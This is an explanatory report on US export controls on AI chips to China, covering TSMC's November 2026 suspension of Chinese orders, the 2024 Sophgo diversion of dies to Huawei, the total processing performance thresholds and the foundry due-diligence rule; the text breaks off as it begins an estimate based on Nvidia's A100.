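# TSMC's November 2026 suspension of Chinese chip orders and the foundry route to AI processors

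## How AI processors are made and how Chinese companies could get them

On 19 November 2026, a US export rule took effect that removed the technical checks that had let foreign factories make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a US licence. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, then gave instructions to halt affected Chinese orders on its processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a licence. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, those customers can generally still order on the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes if their chips use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging.

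An AI processor is a chip that does an enormous number of multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The US company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since 2022. A Chinese company can still try to get access to Nvidia's chips, or it can design its own processor and find a factory to make it. TSMC's suspension affects companies that designed their own processors and turned to a factory abroad to make them.

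### One processor from design to server

Nvidia's H200 is a useful example because the US government agreed to let some Chinese companies buy it. Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factory. Its engineers describe the circuits in code, and design software, most of it from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and from Siemens, turns this code into a geometric layout of every layer of the chip. Nvidia sends the H200's layout to TSMC, which is a foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs).

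TSMC makes processors on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Its machines project the pattern of one layer onto the wafer with light, etch the pattern in and deposit new material, then repeat these steps for dozens of layers over about three months. Each wafer yields a few dozen H200 processors, each with an area of 814 square millimetres and 80 billion transistors. TSMC or a contractor tests the processors while they are still on the wafer and marks the faulty ones, so that nobody attaches expensive memory to them.

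Three other companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips with vertical connections running through them. An H200 has six of these stacks. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC places them beside the processor on a thin slab of silicon that holds the wiring between them, then mounts the assembly on a base that fits a circuit board. Designers of simpler chips can have them packaged by a packaging and test company (OSAT), such as ASE in Taiwan or Amkor in the United States. These companies also do much of the testing of finished AI processors. Server makers such as Foxconn then build the tested processors into machines, commonly eight to a server.

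The process node, which is the generation of manufacturing technology, determines how many transistors fit on the chip and how much electricity each operation uses. Nodes are named in nanometres, though for recent nodes the number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. Most leading AI chips use nodes of 7 nanometres or less. HBM supplies the processor with data. To answer a user's question, the processor has to read much of the model from memory for every word or fragment of a word it produces, and its arithmetic units sit idle if the data arrives late. HBM needs advanced packaging because each stack in an H200 has over a thousand data lines, and an ordinary circuit board cannot carry so many so close together. Advanced packaging also lets a designer join two large processors into one, as Nvidia does in its later Blackwell chips. A Chinese designer who loses access to the node,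 the memory and the packaging therefore loses computing speed as well as energy efficiency.

### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Export laws usually cover goods leaving the country that made the law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, also applies them to some goods made abroad, through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made in Taiwan is subject to US export regulations if it was produced directly with certain US software or technology, or if it was made in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of US technology. The chip must also belong to a category the rule covers, which for AI means advanced computing chips and the machines containing them.

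TSMC cannot avoid the first of these conditions. Its factories use etching, deposition and inspection machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and no foundry produces advanced chips in volume without such equipment. Any dispute over a particular order is therefore about the chip and the customer. If the chip belongs to a controlled category and the customer is Chinese, TSMC, like an exporter in California, needs an export licence, which BIS grants case by case. TSMC has a strong reason to comply, because BIS can cut off its supply of American machines and spare parts.

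Chinese companies cannot avoid the licence requirement by having the chips delivered outside China, either. In June, BIS guidance confirmed that a licence is required for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips will be located, according to the summary in Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the November rule, notes that BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier worldwide licensing scheme, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

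The most important category is 3A090.a, which covers the most powerful AI and data-centre chips. A foundry does not always know what a customer's chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip falls in this category unless an accepted test shows otherwise.

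### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP), a unit that it adopted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is short:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers in the operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' data sheets. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result applies.

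Nvidia rates the H200 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. On 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast, at about 989.5 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 16 gives the same TPP. The formula includes bit length so that a designer cannot move a chip across a legal threshold merely by quoting its speed at a different precision.

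A data-centre chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. The H200 has a TPP more than three times the 4,800 threshold. TPP does not measure memory, however. The H200 has the same TPP as its predecessor, the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory rather than 80 and reads it over 40 per cent faster, so it is better suited to running large models.

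### The ways to AI computing before 19 November

A Chinese company had four broad ways to obtain AI computing. The table splits the first, getting Nvidia chips into China, into lawful and unlawful forms.

| Route | Whose design | Where the chip stands | US legal position before 19 November 2026 | Position since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed purchase from Nvidia | Nvidia | Mostly China or Hong Kong | Licence necessary; ten buyers approved for the H200 | Licence still necessary; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
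| Smuggled Nvidia chips | Nvidia | China | Illegal | Illegal, with licences now necessary for five likely transit countries |
| Renting in data centres abroad | Mostly Nvidia | Outside China | Generally no licence for the rental | Licence necessary above 12,000,000 TPP |
| Foundry route | Chinese company | Mostly China | No licence if the chip passed the accepted checks | Licence necessary for most advanced chips |
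| Chinese factories | Chinese company | China | Controls on the factories' equipment | No comparable change |

### Nvidia chips, licensed and smuggled

Licensed sales did not last long. After a 2025 summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, and in January 2026 the US began to consider applications one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the ten companies that the US approved. The chips went from Taiwan to the United States, where they incurred a 25 per cent tariff, and then to China.

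Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries picked up in August, when Beijing began to admit chips case by case. The US apparently allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

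On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending 25 October. At perhaps $27,000 each, that is about 90,000 chips, which is roughly consistent with another Reuters finding, repeated by AsiaOne, that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

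It agrees much less well with a third figure in the same report, of around 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology, was withholding approval for large imports at the time. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of those chips, each would have cost $4,000. Given what Kessler said in July, sales in earlier quarters cannot make up the difference. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as sales to China or the count is too high. The lower figure, somewhere near 100,000, is the safer estimate of how many chips Chinese companies had bought under licence.

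Smuggling probably brought in far more. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users, including through university purchases and shipment through south-east Asia. Trade statistics give a rough size for one of these channels. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, considers the gap consistent with smuggling on that scale. The gap does not prove smuggling, since two countries' trade records often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods in transit or different customs codes, but a sixfold difference in servers is hard to explain this way.

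*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, gives a much larger estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts for the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. An H200 draws 700 watts itself and around twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would be on the order of a million chips of that generation, or fewer if many of them are Blackwells, which draw more power. The Malaysian gap would buy less than a tenth of that number. The two estimates can both be right, since the Malaysian one covers a single border over two years and the SemiAnalysis one covers all routes into China. But the larger estimate rests on the firm's own data, and there is no official count to compare it with.

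### Renting chips abroad

Renting was the simplest route, because it was generally lawful. BIS stated in an advisory opinion of January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in countries to which shipping the chips required a licence. A Chinese company could use a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore to train a model on Nvidia's newest chips, which Washington did not allow it to buy.

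A Chinese company could not own the data centre's chips without a licence. This requirement covers any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, including foreign subsidiaries. It is older than the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and BIS only restated it in its June guidance. An intermediary without a Chinese parent could buy the chips and rent them out instead. The best known is Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed spent $4.6 billion or more on Nvidia servers, intending to rent them to Chinese customers such as Alibaba, and that it is also under suspicion of smuggling some into China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two firms. The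 case also shows that estimates for rented and smuggled chips are hard to separate, because a server bought for rental can end up in China without another sale.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of an October South China Morning Post article, puts Chinese remote access to foreign computing in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100s and gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald judges that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. That would leave roughly half for everything else, including Nvidia chips bought lawfully over the years and all Chinese-designed processors, whoever made them.

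By August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was studying Chinese companies' remote access to chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the review with the Chinese model Kimi K3, which had drawn attention to how much a company could do with rented chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the November rule is meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

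The rule does this by attaching a condition to the chip, without regulating the rental directly. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The condition continues to apply afterwards, so an operator who bought chips for European customers and later uses them to serve Chinese ones can need a licence too. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network as though they were one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings.

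The limit of 12 million TPP is small compared with the clusters companies use to train leading models, which have tens of thousands of chips or more. At 15,832 TPP each, 757 H200s stay just under the limit. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 36,000, so only 333 fit under the limit. The fastest version of the B300, a later Blackwell, performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000, so 200 of them reach the limit. Nvidia sells these in racks of 72, so a third rack would exceed it. A Chinese developer could still rent small lots in many unconnected places, which would be enough for serving users or for modest experiments but of little use for a large training run, in which all the chips have to exchange results continually.

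The remote-access rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These systems account for a large part of the computing done by China's internet groups. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so the rule did not immediately end existing rentals. It is not yet known whether BIS will grant many licences. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users "contestable". Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act to clarify BIS's authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that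 cannot import the chips.

The same rule also makes it harder to move chips into the region. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files regular reports. On 23 November the US government also put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). The forecast of 2.8 million H100 equivalents predates these restrictions, so it now seems to reflect what Chinese companies had been planning for.

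### Was the foundry route "one of the last remaining routes"?

The phrase comes from the Reuters story in The Straits Times, where it refers to the ways a Chinese company can "produce powerful AI processors", one of which TSMC's suspension might close. It is accurate about production, and if anything cautious. A company with its own design has only ever been able to have it made at a foundry outside mainland China or a factory inside it, and US controls on equipment limit how many advanced chips the Chinese factories can make. The choice outside the mainland is also narrow. Samsung, the main alternative to TSMC, suspended some shipments to Chinese customers at the same time, and Intel, the only other company offering comparable processes to outside customers, is American.

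It would be misleading to describe the foundry route as the way China got its AI computing. Rough estimates put renting and smuggling at around a million chips each, but no count has been published for the foundry route. One unnamed source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November, and Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made those chips. The volumes may have been substantial, but no public evidence shows that they came anywhere near the volume of Nvidia chips.

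"Powerful" also needs qualifying, because the old checks were meant to let through chips that fell outside the US controls, and a processor that passed honestly had to stay below the 3A090.a thresholds. At just under 4,800 TPP, the most that category could leave uncontrolled, it would have had less than a third of the computing power of an H200 and less than a seventh of that of a B200, which the same company could have rented in Johor without breaking any US rule. Such chips are useful, particularly for running finished models in large numbers, but they are a poor substitute for Nvidia's best chips in training new models.

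The foundry route gave a Chinese company control over its processors. They were built around its own software and installed in its own data centres, so a rental provider in Singapore could not switch them off. Their supply did not depend on Nvidia's licences or on Beijing's willingness to admit American chips. Rented Blackwells could not replace that control for a company that wanted to stop needing Nvidia rather than get as much computing as possible this year.

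At the beginning of November 2026, a Chinese internet company could import some H200s, rent Blackwells abroad and, if it had a suitable design, order chips from TSMC. By the end of the month, Nvidia had stopped its shipments, the rentals were subject to a 90-day deadline, and TSMC had suspended Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below. Smuggled chips and chips made in Chinese factories were still available. This account assumes that TSMC knew whose chips it was making and what they could do, but in 2024 the company found that it had not always known.

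## The Sophgo case and the 2024 halt on 7-nanometre AI chips

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs the Ascend line of AI processors, was a TSMC customer until the US government cut it off. The government put Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019, and in 2020 blocked it from getting chips made anywhere with US technology, according to Fortune (2024). TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. Yet in 2022 Huawei released the Ascend 910B, which came to be regarded as the most advanced AI chip available from a Chinese company.

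On 9 October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to find out how they were made, reported on a 910B from one of Huawei's AI training cards, according to Asia Times. The 910B combines several dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in one package. TechInsights found that TSMC had made the die that does the computing.

According to a Taiwanese official cited in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024), an AFP report, TSMC discovered on 11 October that chips it had made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. It stopped shipping to the customer and notified the US and Taiwanese governments. Taiwan's economy ministry said TSMC had not told it the customer's name, only that this was an old client from before the 2020 cut-off. Reuters soon learned from sources that the client was Sophgo, a Chinese chip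 designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. The chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor, according to The Star's *US orders TSMC to halt shipments of chips for AI to China*.

Sophgo and Bitmain both denied any business relationship with Huawei. Sophgo also said it had given TSMC evidence that it was not involved, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. That evidence is not public. The matching dies are strong evidence against Sophgo's claim, because two companies do not independently arrive at the same layout of tens of billions of transistors, but they do not show what Sophgo's managers knew. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions. It also denied ever having brought the 910B to market, which is hard to reconcile with the card that TechInsights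 took apart.

Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which gave it to TSMC, according to TechSpot's account of what Reuters' sources said. Sophgo was a working chip designer with a history at TSMC, though US politicians often call it a Huawei "front" or "shell" company. Its orders therefore looked more ordinary than a new company's would have. In January 2025 the US put Sophgo on the Entity List as well, along with PowerAir, a Singapore company that it suspected of a similar role, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

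### How many chips reached Huawei

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably gone to Huawei (The Japan Times, 2025). Government officials gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a lower figure of more than 2 million and said that Huawei had all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes the passage from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 2.9 million.

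Huawei's estimated spending gives a rough check on the die counts. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, which would be 50,000 wafers at perhaps $10,000 each. About 80 dies of the 910B's size fit on a wafer, making 4 million before TSMC discards the faulty ones. A count of 2.9 million good dies would mean that nearly three-quarters worked, which is plausible for such a large chip on a process that TSMC had been running for years, while a count of 2 million would mean that half failed, a poor result for TSMC. The spending therefore fits the higher counts better, although SemiAnalysis is the source of both the $500 million figure and one of those counts. A congressional committee also gives the $500 million figure in a letter, but took it from SemiAnalysis.

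A 910B needs one of these dies, and its successor, the 910C, needs two. CSIS concluded that 2 million dies were enough for about 750,000 of the newer processors, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Without losses, 2 million dies would make a million 910Cs, so this figure implies that about a quarter fail during assembly. At the same failure rate, 2.9 million dies would make almost 1.1 million processors.

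The 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 12,480, which is 79 per cent of an H200's. In processing power alone, the diverted dies were therefore equivalent to roughly 600,000 to 850,000 H200s, close to the million or so Nvidia chips that smugglers are thought to have brought in. This breach of the rules probably produced the largest gain that any Chinese company made from the foundry route.

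Huawei had to package the dies with high-bandwidth memory, which it got from Samsung, before it could use them, but it did not have to use them all at once. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Even if every processor made in 2025 was a 910C, the two years would have required about 2.1 million dies, so the stock from TSMC could have covered both. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. Huawei has since had to rely more on Chinese factories.

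### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department sent TSMC an "is informed" letter within weeks of the company's report, and TSMC suspended shipments to the affected customers from 11 November 2024.

US export regulations let BIS impose a licence requirement in two ways. It can change the regulations for everyone, which means drafting a rule, agreeing it with other departments and publishing it. Or it can simply inform a particular company by letter that it now needs a licence for certain goods, customers or destinations. The requirement applies once the company receives the letter, but a letter to TSMC does not bind Samsung. BIS does not normally publish these letters, so what is known of this one comes from TSMC's customers and a person who described it to Reuters.

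BIS had used the same method in 2022. It sent letters to Nvidia and AMD about their best AI chips, and to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA about machines for making advanced chips, then turned the restrictions into rules that applied to other companies too.

The letter to TSMC covered China-bound chips of 7-nanometre or more advanced design that power AI accelerators or graphics processors (GPUs). "AI accelerator" is another name for an AI processor, and most of Nvidia's are GPUs, which were first developed to draw images. Executives at several Chinese AI chip designers confirmed to Caixin Global that TSMC had told them it was suspending their production, but had given no details (*TSMC Suspends Shipments of More Advanced Chips to Mainland Clients, Sources Say*, 2024).

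The halt went further than the existing export controls. According to Asia Times, the Chinese trade site Jiwei reported that designers would now have to apply for licences to make AI chips and GPUs at TSMC even if the chips did not violate US export rules. Even companies that had deliberately kept their processors below the legal thresholds lost production. The halt gave Washington time to find out whether other customers were passing chips to Huawei. Jiwei also reported that TSMC had destroyed all the wafers involved in the Sophgo incident, though these can only have been the wafers it still had.

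### Why other advanced orders continued

TSMC could still make chips for Chinese phones and cars at 7 nanometres and below, apparently as a result of bargaining with the US. Wu, a reporter for the Chinese technology site TechNode, relays an account that the Chinese outlet Icsmart attributed to a TSMC insider. In it, the US wanted to bar Chinese companies from TSMC's 7-nanometre and more advanced processes for all chips, while TSMC argued for restricting only AI chips. The talks were continuing when the halt began, and the insider called the suspension temporary.

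That account comes from one unnamed person, but TSMC had an obvious reason to argue this way. Processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 69 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2024, and China accounted for about 11 per cent of its total sales. The argument was also reasonable on security grounds. The US was trying to stop Huawei from getting computing dies for data centres, and phone processors are of little use for that because they are much smaller, are built to run on a battery, and lack the fast connections that let thousands of processors train a model together.

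The halt was harder to apply to car chips, because a self-driving system runs AI models and its main chip is effectively an AI processor. Asia Times reproduces a list from the Chinese news site TMTPost of companies that used TSMC for AI chips and GPUs. It includes Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin, but also Horizon Robotics, Black Sesame and the carmakers Nio and Xiaopeng, whose chips go into vehicles. Jiwei reported that supply of the vehicle chips could continue. TSMC and the Commerce Department were still discussing the detailed rules for shipments, and that week's reports do not establish exactly which chips the halt covered.

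The letter also did not cover older processes. Chinese designers could still order any previously legal chip at 16 and 12 nanometres, including AI processors. AI processors made on these processes can run smaller models.

The halt did not permanently end access to 7-nanometre production. The January 2025 rule allowed some chips that passed certain checks, which may explain the access that The Straits Times reported just before the November 2026 rule.

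### The investigation of TSMC

The first report that the Commerce Department was looking into TSMC's work with Huawei appeared in mid-October 2024, before the TechInsights finding was widely known. TSMC said on 23 October that it was not aware of any investigation into it. By April 2025, two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that the department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that a settlement could cost the company $1 billion or more.

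BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules, which would be $1 billion on SemiAnalysis's figure of $500 million. Companies usually pay far less than the maximum, though. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) mentions the hard-disk maker Seagate, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei, or about 27 per cent of their value. At the same rate, TSMC would pay less than $140 million. A $1 billion penalty would therefore have been unusually harsh, and would have suggested that BIS considered advanced AI chips a much more serious matter than disk drives.

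At his nomination hearing in February 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs BIS, called the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei "a huge concern" and said that strong enforcement was critical.

BIS usually begins a formal case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations, the value of the transactions and the proposed penalty. The company then has 30 days to respond. BIS had not yet taken formal action in April 2025, according to Taiwan News. SemiAnalysis wrote that month that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", which went beyond what Reuters' sources had said.

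The record since then is thin and somewhat contradictory. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" for nearly 3 million chips, as though the case were closed. In August 2026 he wrote to Kessler that TSMC faced a "potential $1 billion penalty" (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The August letter is more specific and easier to reconcile with TSMC's annual report for 2025, in which the company says it has been cooperating with the authorities' requests for information since October 2024 and mentions no settlement. There has been no public sign of a settlement since. At the end of 2026, either the case is probably still open or BIS has stopped pursuing it without saying so.

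A fine of $1 billion would be less than 2 per cent of TSMC's 2025 profit of $55.2 billion, so the company could easily afford it. It has more to fear from losing American equipment or from tighter rules on all its Chinese customers, and the tighter rules came about without any fine.

### What a foundry can see

TSMC receives a layout and a customer's name. Its engineers can tell from the layout how large the die is and roughly how many transistors it has, and they can often recognise the repeated blocks of an AI processor, but they cannot tell who drew the layout. If the customer collects bare dies and has them packaged elsewhere, as happened here, TSMC does not see the finished processor or the server it goes into.

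Some of the warning signs were visible. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that the die had tens of billions of transistors, which made it difficult and expensive to develop, yet the order came from a little-known affiliate of a bitcoin-mining company. The order was also very large for Sophgo, and someone could have asked who was going to buy 3 million large AI chips from it. Even if the whole $500 million had fallen in 2024, though, it would have been about 0.6 per cent of TSMC's revenue, which is easy to overlook at a company with over 500 customers.

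If two dies give the 910C a TPP of 12,480, each contributes 6,240, well above the 3A090.a threshold of 4,800. Under the thresholds in force since late 2023, TSMC would therefore have needed a licence to ship the die to China even if Sophgo had designed it and used every one itself. A correct measurement of the die's computing power would have stopped the later orders even if no one had discovered the real customer.

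TSMC says it cannot always make that measurement. In its annual report for 2024, it wrote mainly about its limited view of where chips go and about business partners or third parties who might divert them. The report for 2025 adds that export controls often depend on performance characteristics that foundries "may not be able to verify independently", and it includes customers among those who might divert chips. The point about performance is partly fair, because a finished processor's speed depends on its clock rate, how many of its computing units the designer switches on and how many dies share a package, and the designer decides much of this after the wafers have left TSMC. But a foundry can still work out an upper limit from the layout, and TSMC should have tried to do so for a die as large as the 910B's, made at 7 nanometres and full of multiplication units.

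After an internal investigation, TSMC ended its business with PowerAir in early 2025. Under the November 2024 letter, TSMC still had to know what a chip was for, and a customer willing to lie about who designed it could also lie about its purpose. Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry could no longer simply take an unapproved customer's word for what its chip could do. Alper, reporting for Reuters, describes the rule as a response to the Sophgo revelations.

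## The US foundry rule before and after November 2026

The January 2025 rule replaced a warning sign that had proved too weak. From October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected foundries to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, and to ask BIS for guidance if doubts remained. BIS (2025) later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that the warning sign did not help foundries check customers' claims about such chips. The die that Sophgo ordered was probably one of them. About 80 fit on a wafer, which implies an area of roughly 670 square millimetres. At the transistor density of Nvidia's A100, another large 7-nanometre chip, a die of that size would have about 44 billion transistors.

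BIS also accepted part of TSMC's later argument that a chip's performance is hard to verify, noting that a contract can even forbid the foundry to analyse a customer's design file. BIS therefore based the new rule on the process node, which the foundry always knows because it runs the process, and the number of transistors, which the foundry can work out with the company that packages the chip.

### Which chips the rule covers

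The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and foundries had to comply from 31 January. It covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, if they are made on a 16/14-nanometre or smaller process or have non-planar transistors (Federal Register, 2025).

A transistor is a switch in which an electrode called the gate turns a current on and off. In a planar transistor, the current flows through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon, and the gate lies on top. In a non-planar transistor, the channel is a thin fin that stands up from the surface, and the gate covers three of its sides. In the newest processes, the gate surrounds the channel. Covering more of the channel gives the gate better control over the current, so the transistor can be smaller and waste less electricity. TSMC changed to fins at 16 nanometres, while its 28-nanometre process is planar. Intel had already introduced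 fins at 22 nanometres, and a rule based on the node alone would not have covered that process. Companies also name their nodes as they like, so BIS defined "16/14 nanometer" by reference to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap.

A foundry has to presume that any chip of this kind belongs to category 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres. The presumption about data centres greatly widens the rule's reach, because a chip with a TPP below 4,800 is normally outside 3A090.a if it was not designed or marketed for them. That exclusion covers phone processors and most chips for cars and televisions, but a foundry has to treat these as data-centre chips too until it has one of the accepted reasons not to.

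The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging and test companies. Anyone who exports the chip later goes by its actual performance, so a company shipping phones does not have to presume anything about the processors inside. In practice, the rule covers the transfer of chips from a foundry to their designer or a packaging company, which is where TSMC had lost track of Sophgo's dies. BIS expected most ordinary orders to overcome the presumption in one of the three ways, and estimated that the rule would add only 375 licence applications a year.

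### Three ways to overcome the presumption

If BIS has approved a chip's designer, the foundry can rely on the designer's own statement that the chip is outside 3A090.a. The foundry needs a data sheet or similar document that shows this and gives the chip's TPP and performance density (TPP per square millimetre). BIS's initial list had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Taiwan's MediaTek, Boeing and the payments company Block.

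BIS also accepts statements from "authorized" designers, a provisional status for companies it has not yet vetted. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in BIS's groups A:1 and A:5, which are mostly US allies. They must not be located in China or have a Chinese parent. They must also supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS every three months if it makes 3A090.a chips for them. The information includes a vetting form with questions such as whether the customer lacks a website, whether it is paying more than the market price and whether the order is too large for a company of its size. The foundry has to resolve any "yes" before it goes ahead. Sophgo would have had trouble with the question about size, but as a Chinese company it could not have become authorized anyway.

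From 13 April 2026, an authorized designer was originally going to need a pending application for full approval, and would lose its status 180 days after applying. A few days before then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the start date to 31 December 2026.

A designer with neither status could rely on the foundry's own transistor count. The foundry had to package the chip itself, outside China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and attest that the finished package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS reasoned that a foundry that packages the chip knows what is in the package and does not need to rely on the customer's account.

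Alternatively, an approved packaging and test company could package the chip and make the same attestation. BIS initially approved 24 of these companies, including ASE, Amkor, TSMC and Samsung.

Chinese designers could use both kinds of transistor count. If a company in Shenzhen designed a processor with 20 billion transistors, and ASE packaged it in Taiwan with high-bandwidth memory and confirmed the count, TSMC no longer had to presume that the processor was a 3A090.a chip. The company could not avoid the presumption for a larger processor by splitting it into several dies, because BIS adds up the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in a package, so three 20-billion-transistor dies count as 60 billion transistors.

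The limit stays at 30 billion transistors for chips with high-bandwidth memory. For chips without it, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The legal text gives no figure for 2028, presumably by oversight.

A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This usually gives too high a figure, because no real chip fills its whole area at maximum density, but if the result is under the limit, the foundry can be sure that the chip is too. In close cases, it can use standard design-checking software to count the transistors in the layout file.

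### How powerful a chip under 30 billion transistors could be

Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, is a good basis for an estimate, because it is a data-centre AI processor that TSMC made at 7 nanometres. According to Nvidia's published figures, it has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres and performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,992. Suppose a Chinese designer made a smaller chip of the same kind, with the same density and the same share of its area devoted to arithmetic:

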